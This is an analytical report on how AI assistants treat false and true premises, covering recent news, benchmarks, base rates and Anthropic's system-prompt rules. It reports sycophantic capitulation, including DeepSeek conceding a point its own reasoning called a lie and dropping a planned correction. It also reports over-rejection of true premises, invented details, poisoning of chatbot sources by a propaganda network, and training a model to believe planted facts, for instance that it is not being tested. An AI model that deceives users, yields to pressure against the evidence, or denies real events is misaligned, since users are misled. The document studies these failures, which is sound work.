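| Model and method | Challenged false premises | Challenged sound premises |
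|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction on every question | 74% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction on selected questions | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction on every question | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction on selected questions | 41% | 16% |

When the instruction was included with every question, Qwen challenged true premises slightly more often than false ones. Llama invented objections such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is an antibiotic ointment. Wagner's explanation is that the instruction made the models more willing to object but didn't add to their knowledge, so they were no better at recognizing when they should.

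Models' tendency to reject premises depends heavily on how the developer words the task. Wang and colleagues are therefore too broad when they cite this work as evidence that models have a strong tendency to reject premises whether or not they are true. When Wagner asked the models directly whether a question was sound, they mostly affirmed that it was. On a scale where 1 means certainly sound, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false premises. The same model could thus approve nearly all questions under one prompt and challenge about three quarters of them under another.

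The models contained some information about whether a premise was false that didn't show up in their answers. Wagner trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside each model as it processed a question. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes of this kind scored between 0.69 and 0.78 at separating false from sound premises in CREPE. The models' confidence in their own answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, so a confident answer was almost no evidence that the premise was sound.

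Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction to challenge. This cut wrong challenges to 14 and 16 percent, but the models missed more than half of the false premises. Not every challenge to a false premise was a good correction. When every question got the instruction, an automatic comparison with reference corrections confirmed a correct challenge for only 47 percent of the false premises with Llama and 61 percent with Qwen. Both models were small, and larger ones may judge premises better.

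### Invented things and rare real ones

Models can also be unable to distinguish something real but obscure from something that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, studied this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They built these from parts of real ones and dropped any that appeared in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books and other text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested 21 models, six on the full set and the rest on parts of it.

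Models did better when a question left open whether something existed. On average, the six models treated an invented thing as real in 16 percent of answers to questions such as "Is there anything called X?" and 33 percent of answers to questions about its meaning. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS 20B with low reasoning, which went wrong on 5 percent of questions about whether invented events, places and works existed and 80 percent of questions about where they were or happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception for such names, going wrong on about 29 percent of questions about existence and about the same share of questions about meaning. An assistant might therefore catch more false premises if it turned "Why did X happen?" into "Did X happen?" before answering, although Jung and Gonen didn't test that step.

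The models that most often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often when the thing was real and common, so part of their good performance may come from general caution. Jung and Gonen also tested rare real things, which appeared no more than 15 times in Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare things and 0.32 with the rate for common things.

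Recent news poses a similar problem. A minister's resignation last week may be widely reported, but to a model whose training data ended in June, it is at least as unfamiliar as an obscure medical term. An instruction to doubt unfamiliar things would apply to both the real resignation and an invented one.

In their benchmark, Jung and Gonen label a name non-existent if it doesn't appear in Dolma, and they acknowledge that the collection's cutoff is 2023. If miners at a place called Dock Hill went on strike in 2026, the "non-existent" label would be wrong. This matters little for a random medical term, but a similar method would be unsafe for inventing news events unless someone also checked recent reports.

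Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps assistants recognize an invented thing, probably because the search finds no matches. A lack of matches is good evidence that a supposedly established medical term is invented, but much weaker evidence that an event reported ten minutes ago is, since a real event that recent might have no matches yet.

### The base rate worked through

A premise checker can do well on a balanced test and still be wrong in most of its rejections when false premises are rare. On Syn-QA² with web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 281 of 300 false premises but also rejected 71 of 300 true ones, or about 24 percent.

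Suppose users ask 1,000 questions with one premise each, and 13 percent of the premises are false. That makes 130 false premises and 870 true ones.

- Right rejections: 130 × 281/300, or about 122
- Wrong rejections: 870 × 71/300, or about 206

The checker rejects about 328 premises, and only 122 of those rejections, or 37 percent, are correct. It catches almost all the false premises, but there are so many more true ones that most of its rejections are errors. That percentage depends strongly on the base rate of false premises.

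| Share of premises that are false | Right rejections per 1,000 | Wrong rejections per 1,000 | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 225 | 17% |
| 13% | 122 | 206 | 37% |
| 25% | 234 | 178 | 57% |
| 50% | 468 | 118 | 80% |

In a test with equal numbers of true and false premises, 80 percent of this checker's rejections would be right. That figure alone doesn't show that an assistant can safely contradict users whenever the checker labels a premise false, because the share of correct rejections falls when false premises are less common. For nine in ten rejections to be right when 13 percent of premises are false, the checker could wrongly reject no more than about 1.6 percent of true premises.

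These figures cover verdicts on single premises, not the replies users would read. Wang and colleagues also scored full replies on Syn-QA² with web search. With the basic extract-and-check method, Gemini corrected 93 percent of false premises and wrongly rejected 23 percent of true ones. With plain answering, it corrected 89 percent and wrongly rejected about 8 percent.

In 1,000 questions with 130 false premises, plain answering would therefore correct about 116 of the false premises and wrongly reject about 70 true ones. The extract-and-check method would correct about 121 and wrongly reject about 200. Gemini had little need for a separate check on this benchmark because it already corrected most false premises without one.

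The 13 percent is a rough estimate. The researchers labeled 100 user messages that ended with a question mark, all taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. With a sample that small, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 8 to 21 percent. Two annotators also disagreed on 15 of the 100 questions, more than the 13 they counted as having a false premise. Earlier collections of natural questions had rates of 21 and 25 percent.

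Syn-QA² is also artificial. It creates false premises by swapping names in database entries, so some are absurd, like the one about Anne Frank and Goethe. Real mistakes are usually more plausible, so a checker might catch fewer of them. The true premises are database facts, many of them obscure, and Gemini might reject fewer if they were about familiar subjects.

Reweighting can also reverse a comparison between models. In the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning raised the overall accuracy of Qwen 3 8B from 65 to 68 percent. If only 13 percent of the claims were false, reasoning would lower its accuracy from about 74 to 69 percent, because it made the model less accurate on true claims.

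### Tests in which models rarely objected

Two other studies found almost no wrong rejections. *RPCBench* (2026) covers requests for recommendations, some with a flawed premise. The researchers made a sound and a flawed version of 400 requests, differing only in the error, and gave both to 11 models. The models wrongly objected to 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or about 0.5 percent, and noticed the error in 49 percent of the flawed ones. If 13 percent of requests had a flawed premise, about 93 percent of the models' objections would be right.

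*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines a small language model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up an answer to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises but refused only 0.7 percent of 150 questions it could have answered. Users of such a model would seldom see a true premise rejected and often get a confident answer about something that doesn't exist.

How often language models reject true premises varies with how they are set up. In tests by Wagner and by Wang and colleagues, most wrong rejections came after the researchers told a model to look for false premises or added a separate check. Without these measures, models more often made the opposite error of accepting false premises. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture doesn't fit this pattern well, since Wired's question didn't tell it to look for false premises, and these benchmarks can't explain it.

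### From stable facts to news

With news, as in these studies, a checker that treats unproven premises as false will reject true ones, and a test without true premises won't reveal this. The percentages apply much less well to news. Gemini accepted 74 percent of true premises on Syn-QA² without documents because it could recall many of the facts. It could not recall events after its training cutoff, so without search it would probably accept fewer true premises about them. With search it might do better, because major news gets far more coverage than an obscure database entry, though not in the first minutes after an event.

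Correct answers also change over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) finds that a model can lose points for an up-to-date answer when a benchmark's reference answers are old. In one test, adding the original, outdated passage to the question shifted models' answers toward older facts. Similarly, a premise checker that relies on last month's article about a minister in office could reject the true premise that she has since resigned.

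The base rate of false premises in news questions is also unknown, since most of the 100 WildChat questions presumably had nothing to do with the news. False premises could be more common during a breaking story, when rumors spread quickly, and much less common a week later. A fixed threshold for rejecting premises would suit neither situation.

None of the benchmarks described here pairs true and false premises about events after a model's cutoff, but several include part of what such a test would need. The news questions that Pęzik and colleagues used to locate training cutoffs concern real, unpredictable events, many of which happened after the cutoffs of the models they tested. There are no matching questions about events that didn't happen, so the set could show whether a model wrongly rejects true premises but not whether it wrongly accepts false ones.

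*LiveFact* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Its December 2025 edition has 4,222 claims from recent news, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous. It also tests models at different times relative to an event, since the available evidence changes. Leading models often chose "Ambiguous" even when there was enough evidence to call a claim fake, which is the opposite of a flat denial. But asking a model to classify a claim signals that the claim's truth is in question, which a user's question like "Why did she resign?" does not do.

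*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes separate grading instructions for ordinary and false-premise questions in InfoDeepSeek, a test for models that search. An answer to a false-premise question counts as correct only if it identifies the same error as the reference. A model therefore gets no credit for rejecting a true premise instead, for example by denying Maduro's capture when the false part of the question was that his escorts wore fatigues.

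A suitable news benchmark could ask "Why did she resign?" about each minister who resigned after a model's training cutoff and about a colleague who stayed in office. Evaluators would ask both questions with search on and off, and record wrong rejections, wrong acceptances and "I cannot tell" answers separately. They would also have to date every label, because the colleague might resign the following week, and replace the questions as newer models were trained on the events.

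## How assistants come to accept false reports

An assistant can accept a false report by going along with what the user assumes, by giving way when the user insists, or by repeating false pages that its search has found. For example, after Russia shelled Kyiv's Pechersk Lavra monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. An assistant that trusted its users completely would answer "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" with a motive. Preventing such answers is the reason for making assistants sceptical.

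### Going along with the user

The monastery question comes from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), all the chatbots corrected the monastery question, and on average they debunked about three quarters of the false stories. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either.

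Assistants also miss errors outside the news. The British consumer organisation Which? planted a wrong annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, in a test question. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which models of the GPT-4 generation mostly complied with illogical medical requests, although they had the information to object. Researchers call this "sycophancy", a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.

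Those models could have checked the request against facts they had learned. A model has no such facts about last week's news, so it might be even easier to fool. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), a study of small open models, complicates that expectation. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to build a model that acts on any false fact placed in its prompt, so that safety researchers could, for example, convince it that nobody was testing it.

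Researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated false facts as true. Each document followed a prompt that stated its false fact. The researchers then put new false facts in the model's prompt and counted how often it acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this "belief rate" rose from 9 percent before training to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts.

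The false facts fell into four groups. Some contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that light travels more slowly than sound. Others were plausible errors that only an expert would notice. The third group were altered versions of events before the model's cutoff, and the fourth were invented events after it, such as a March 2026 announcement that the physics laboratory CERN had found a "chrono force".

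The researchers also trained separate models on one false fact each for comparison. On some tests, the model that read its facts from the prompt came close to these separately trained models for three of the groups, but it fell short of them on every test for events after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knew nothing about these events, so it attributed them to the text it had been given. They count that as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Attributing the claim would be good behavior for a news assistant, since a reader who sees "according to the text provided" knows where the claim comes from.

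However, a model can name the source of a claim without doubting it. Before the training, Qwen3-8B went along with some of the false facts, even though it almost always named the prompt as their source. The facts were also in a system prompt, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's question, and larger models may respond differently.

A trained model that accepted a false event could also invent details about it. One prompt stated that the actor Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026 to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about his upcoming films, the model reported the retirement as fact and made up a name and a town for the pottery studio. Models can also invent details when they deny a real event. ChatGPT, for example, denied Maduro's capture and added an unfounded story about misleading headlines.

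### Giving way when the user insists

An assistant that corrects a false premise may drop the correction later in the conversation. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 false-premise questions from CREPE, the collection of Reddit posts. A language model played a user who never doubts the premise. After each reply, the simulated user added one sentence of argument, choosing among 24 tactics, for up to 25 turns. A judge model recorded a collapse when the assistant asserted the false premise as its own unqualified claim.

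| Model | Failed to correct in its first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

The models seldom accepted the premises at first, but CREPE has been public for years, so their training data may have included its questions. The collapse rates include questions whose premise a model failed to correct in its first reply. Excluding those, the models abandoned between 23 and 48 percent of their corrections within five turns.

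In one conversation, the simulated user maintained that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek explained that the sensors respond to metal and held to this for eleven turns, then agreed with the user on the twelfth. In its written reasoning, it described the agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analyzed cases where the model gave in. They conclude that the models chose to please the user. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer, but in those cases the models evidently still had the correct information.

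Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have biased its own score. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 86 percent of a sample of turns from these conversations.

Much milder pressure can also change an answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?", which contains no information, made models change 4 to 11 percent of their answers. When users asserted a false counter-claim, the models reversed 13 to 27.5 percent of their initially correct judgments.

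The simulated user in Tang and colleagues' test was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. A developer who saw only these results might train an assistant never to back down. But the users who showed ChatGPT screenshots of Maduro's capture were right, and ChatGPT was wrong not to change its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eleven leading models, warns that a rate of changed answers counts both self-corrections and capitulations. It also found that the models' rankings when a user stated an opposing opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings when a user merely challenged the answer, so a model that keeps its answer after "Are you sure?" may still give in to "No, it was Ukraine."

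An assistant should treat a user's insistence as weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose 90 percent of users who are right would insist when the assistant disputes their claim, and 60 percent of users who are wrong would do the same. Insistence then multiplies the odds that the user is right by 1.5, so an assistant that started at 50 percent should move to 60 percent and look for better evidence. Hearing the same claim a tenth time should hardly move it further, because a user who has insisted nine times will probably insist again, right or wrong.

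### Repeating false pages

An assistant that searches to settle such a dispute can find the false report itself. In February 2026, a BBC technology journalist tested this with a blog post claiming he was the world's best hot dog-eating tech reporter and describing an event that never took place. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that leading AI systems were citing the post as fact within 24 hours. The article lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the affected products.

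The journalist had picked a subject that presumably no one else had written about, so no other pages competed with his. Breaking news can have the same problem in its first hours, but a large event soon gets so much independent reporting that a single false page matters little.

A false claim can also appear on many web pages. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that six of them repeated the invented story as fact. The story came from the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish large amounts of material for AI systems to pick up. The question asked whether Grosu had made the comparison without assuming that he had, so neutral wording did not prevent the error. Counting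 pages would not have helped either, because 150 sites that repeat one source are little better evidence than one site.

Blocking a source may not keep its content out of an assistant's answers. Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

AI agents can also keep accepting false claims after the promoters stop spreading them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built a simulated web for groups of AI agents and had some of the agents promote invented claims. The other agents could search the web, exchange messages and keep notes, and any agent that accepted a claim published an article supporting it. In the worst case, 96 percent of the other agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely declined after the promoters stopped,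 because their articles and the notes of the agents they had convinced remained. Real assistants don't normally publish an article whenever they believe something, but acceptance also stayed high in a version without those articles.

Yu and colleagues compared general precautions with corrections aimed at a particular claim. The corrections worked better, in the best case reducing acceptance from 84.4 to 27.8 percent. This suggests that a published fact-check of the claim would help a news assistant more than a standing instruction to be careful.

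### Full Fact's trial

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how much its own corrections help. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again afterward. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) through the companies' APIs.

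Full Fact, which reported the results in August, identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterward, and some entries cover several models. Most concern pictures and video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a fake photograph of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Written sources also led to errors. One Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, but then cited fake news articles as evidence that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

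After the fact-checks appeared, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's articles to correct their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in the House of Commons. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission.

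The assistants also rejected some true information. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and still said so after Full Fact had published its article. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. When asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but made up a quotation from Mamdani. On the second attempt it again said no and dropped the quotation, but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

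Full Fact doesn't report how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the trial did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that its tested models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks may already have been available for the models to find, so it doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

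### Refusals and falsehoods in NewsGuard's audits

An assistant can avoid repeating falsehoods by declining to answer, and NewsGuard's audits give some idea of what happened when chatbots stopped declining. The company regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news, using three types of prompt, one of which assumes that the claim is true (Euronews, 2025). It sorts the answers into those that repeat the claim, those that debunk it and those that give no real response.

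NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The June and July 2025 audits cover part of the time between. In the table, the August figures for debunking are the remainder after subtracting the other two categories, and the last column excludes prompts that got no response.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked it | Repeated, as a share of answered prompts |
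|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 and debunks by 14. NewsGuard's summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, cites the chatbots' growing tendency to answer everything as a key factor in the rise in falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the same changes, including web access, made the chatbots more useful for some prompts. If a repeated falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good, users ended up slightly worse off, but by much less than the doubling of the falsehood rate suggests.

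The loss of refusals can't fully explain the increase, because the share of answers that repeated a falsehood also rose, from 26 to 35 percent. The chatbots may have begun to answer the hardest prompts, their new search tools may have led them to bad pages, or the claims in August 2025 may have been harder to check.

Refusals and false answers can also fall together, as they did between June and July 2025. NewsGuard attributes the poor June results to breaking news, including the start of the Israel-Iran war, when reliable information was scarce or arrived later than false claims. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July went better partly because it had fewer such events. The rate of false answers then rose from 20 to 35 percent in a month, which is another reason not to read too much into a comparison of any two audits. The rates for individual chatbots in August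 2025 are consistent with 30 prompts each, so Claude's 10 percent, the best result, would be three false answers, and Perplexity's 47 percent would be fourteen.

NewsGuard's later audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), shows no return to the 2024 level. It reports that eleven chatbots repeated more than 28 percent of false claims. NewsGuard doesn't want the refusals back. The Decoder quotes its view that refusing created an "illusion of safety" while leaving users uninformed.

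### Checking a report or denying an event

These failures are a good reason for assistants to check claims from users and web pages against independent sources. They don't justify denying an event just because the model has no record of it. The tests by NPR, NewsGuard, and Tang and colleagues used only false claims, so they don't measure how often assistants deny true ones.

Finding no report of an event can still be strong evidence against it if the assistant has looked in the right place. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes an error the search engine's AI made in June 2026. The death of a sitting US president would lead every major news site within minutes. An assistant that searched those sites an hour later and found nothing could firmly reject the claim.

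An event's absence from old training data doesn't show that it didn't happen. The monastery question combines the true premise that someone struck the monastery with the false premise that Ukraine did. A model whose training data ended in May 2026 has no record of either. If it took that gap as proof that nothing happened, it would correctly reject the claim about Ukraine but also deny that the strike happened. In its answer to NPR, Gemini attributed the accusation to Russian disinformation and confirmed that there had been "a major military strike".

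## What developers train and instruct assistants to do

In its answer to NPR, Gemini confirmed the strike on the monastery and rejected the claim about who was responsible. Developers can encourage answers like this through training or the system prompt. They disclose little about training, but Anthropic's published prompts for Claude go back to July 2024 and show how the company's instructions on recent news have changed.

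### Anthropic's rules for events after the cutoff

In the July 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose knowledge cutoff was April 2024, Anthropic told the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the present. The model had to infer from this instruction that, if a user said a minister had resigned last week, it should say it had no news since April and not insist that she was still in office.

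In September 2024, Anthropic added a rule that Claude should never call reported events after its cutoff "unverified or rumors" and should just mention the cutoff. In October, it extended the rule to also bar Claude from suggesting that an event "only allegedly happened" or that a report was inaccurate. Claude could discuss the event as the user described it, "without ever confirming or denying" that it had occurred.

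One reason to ban the word "unverified" is that "the resignation is unverified" sounds like a judgment on the news reports. A model without search can't verify such an event, but it can say "I can't verify the resignation", which is clearly about the assistant. Perplexity blurred this distinction when it told Wired that Maduro's capture was "not supported by credible reporting".

| Prompt | Instruction on events after the cutoff | Instruction on search |
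|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | Answer like a well-informed person from the cutoff month | None |
| September 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | Never call them unverified or rumors | None |
| October 2024, Sonnet 3.5 | Never suggest that they are doubtful, and neither confirm nor deny them | None |
| May 2025, Opus 4 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them | None |
| September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | Search, because the model can't know what happened | Search without asking permission |
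| November 2025, Sonnet 4.5 | Avoid agreeing with or denying claims about them | Tell the user that they can turn on search |
| April 2026, Opus 4.7 | The same, and explicitly admit not knowing | Direct the user to search |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that need a search to verify | Direct the user to search |

In the May 2025 prompt, Anthropic also warned Claude that a message might contain "a false statement or presupposition", which it should check if uncertain. By the end of July, Anthropic had added a passage telling Claude to point out a lack of evidence when a user presented "unverifiable" claims. Without search, Claude can't verify a claim that someone resigned last week, so the new passage called for pointing out the lack of evidence even though another rule was to take no position. The new passage was mostly about theories and ideas, so Anthropic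 probably didn't have news in mind. The September 2025 prompt for Sonnet 4.5 includes neither the line about presuppositions nor the passage about unverifiable claims.

That September prompt came closest to what ChatGPT needed on the morning of Maduro's capture. It instructed Claude to take special care to search when asked about "deaths, elections, appointments, or major incidents". The rule depends on the type of event, so it requires a search even when the premise seems unlikely. The prompt also warned Claude against drawing overconfident conclusions from search results "or lack thereof".

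Anthropic removed these instructions from the published prompt on 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the capture. The replacement is written as if search is turned off. Claude still searched when Wired asked about Maduro, so something other than the published text must have caused it to search. Anthropic may have moved its search instructions to a part of the prompt that it doesn't publish, or trained the model to search without them.

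### Small changes in wording

The November rule covered events that "occurred" after the cutoff, so a model that wrongly treated a real event as false could fail to apply it. In the February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic closed this gap by changing the phrase to "occurred or might have occurred". Anthropic had used similar wording, such as "may have happened", in earlier prompts but dropped it in 2025. The new wording appeared a month after the denials of Maduro's capture, but Anthropic gives no reason for the change.

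The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, keeps this wording. It adds that Claude "often can't know either way" and should explicitly tell the user so. When asked, for example, who holds an office, Claude should give its most recent information, acknowledge that it may be outdated and direct the user to web search. It should also say when it isn't "absolutely certain" that what it recalls is true and relevant, which, taken literally, would require a warning on almost every answer. The prompt ends by telling Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, but to say when later developments could have made its knowledge outdated.

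Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a shorter version, with a cutoff of June 2026. It drops the word "absolutely" and tells Claude to say it doesn't know "rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a fact. It also narrows the main rule, under which Opus 4.7 must not deny any claim about events after its cutoff, which would include a claim that the Moon split in two last month. Fable 5.1 has to stay neutral only on claims it can't verify without search, so it can reject absurd ones from general knowledge.

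ChatGPT's answer to Wired would have broken these rules twice. It denied an event it couldn't check ("That didn't happen"), and it presented old information about an officeholder as current ("Maduro is still in power") instead of warning that it might be outdated. Its third mistake was to invent an explanation of how the user had become confused, which the section on the cutoff doesn't address. The closest rule, against speculating about people's motivations, is in a passage about mental health and was probably written for a different kind of conversation.

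### What the published prompts leave out

Anthropic calls the published texts its "core" system prompts, and Claude apparently also receives other instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of these when he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and said that extra blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citations, follow the main prompt depending on which features are on.

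A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's description of the published text as the core of the prompt. The unpublished instructions may matter most for a question about the news, because they would determine when Claude searches and how it treats the results. The published rules mainly show how Anthropic wants Claude to behave when it can't look anything up.

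Anthropic notes that the prompts also don't apply when developers use Claude through its programming interface (API). Researchers who use the API are therefore testing Claude without these rules unless they add them, and their results may be a poor guide to how the Claude app handles an unverified premise.

Publishing an instruction also doesn't show that a model follows it. Anthropic's prompt pages give no measurements of how often Claude stays neutral on events after its cutoff. Phan and Nguyen found that models often still gave outdated answers when the system prompt included the current date. In Wagner's study, telling small models to point out false assumptions also led them to challenge many sound premises.

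### Writing single facts into the prompt

In several prompts from May 2025 onward, Anthropic told Claude directly that Donald Trump won the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025. The first models to receive this information had a reliable cutoff of the end of January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration. Training data are thinnest for the period just before a cutoff, and Joe Biden was the president in years of older text.

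In Republic World's test, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that Trump was not the sitting president. Developers can easily prevent this error by adding a line to the prompt. Anthropic told Claude not to mention the election result unless it was relevant, presumably to keep it out of unrelated conversations.

Cutoff dates alone don't determine which prompts include the passage. Anthropic left it out for Opus 4.5, which has a cutoff of May 2025, but restored it for Opus 4.6, which has the same cutoff. The prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose cutoffs are August 2025 and January 2026, don't include it. Anthropic doesn't explain why it restored the passage for Opus 4.6. Perhaps tests showed that the model still made the mistake, or perhaps the company was being careful.

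In a more recent example, US export controls led to a temporary suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the cutoff of Claude Opus 5 as May 2026, so the model could not have learned about the suspension from its training data. According to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Details Post-Cutoff Export Control Suspension*, a short online summary, Anthropic described the suspension in the system prompt and told the model how to handle questions about it. Without that text, Opus 5 could not have confirmed the true premise in a question such as "Why was Fable 5 suspended?"

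Anthropic also updates older models in this way. A later version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the company's models, although both were released well after Opus 4.7's training data end. It adds that if earlier messages in a chat name another model as their source or give a different cutoff, those details may be accurate. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, doubted that GPT-5 was real when it edited Blair's newsletter.

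This method works for a few facts that many people ask about, but it can't cover the news in general. Suppose Anthropic added 200 events a day to the prompt and described each in 30 words. After four months, the list would contain about 720,000 words, or very roughly 960,000 tokens. Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens of input, so the list would leave little room for the conversation. The model would also have to process the whole list to answer any question, even one unrelated to the news.

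Frequent changes to a prompt also use more computing power. A company can process the unchanging part of a prompt once and reuse the result, a technique called caching, but a new headline near the top would force the system to process everything after it again. Willison points out that the current date appears near the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which makes sense for this reason.

Someone also has to notice that the prompt needs a new fact. Wired asked about Maduro within hours of his capture, so someone would have had to add a correction to the prompt that same morning. Facts in a prompt can also go out of date. "Donald Trump is the current president" will eventually be false, and a model might give it more weight than a correct news report because it comes from the developer. A prompt also can't list everything that hasn't happened, so it doesn't protect against invented reports. Web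 search avoids most of these problems by finding only the facts needed for each question.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 editions rank possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They list outdated information as one source of uncertainty. Under these editions, a model should generally tell the user about doubts it can't resolve through reasoning or tools. The Model Spec also instructs models not to agree with users merely to please them.

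ChatGPT gave Wired the worst kind of answer in this ranking. But the ranking helps only if a model recognizes that it is uncertain. A model that treats its memory as complete would classify "That didn't happen" as a confident right answer, which ranks highest. Anthropic's rule is more specific because it only requires a model to notice that an event could have happened after its cutoff. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec have no equivalent rule. They also describe how models should behave, so they don't cover how a separate router decides whether to search.

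xAI began publishing prompts for Grok in 2025. One told the model that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff. This may be a fair description of a product that searches the web and X all the time, but it is wrong about the model's memory. If the assistant didn't search, a model that believed the statement would have every reason to treat a missing record as proof that nothing had happened. Another 2025 prompt, for the version that replies to posts on X, told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream media. That could help against a mistaken article, but it could also make Grok slower to accept accurate news reports of a surprising event.

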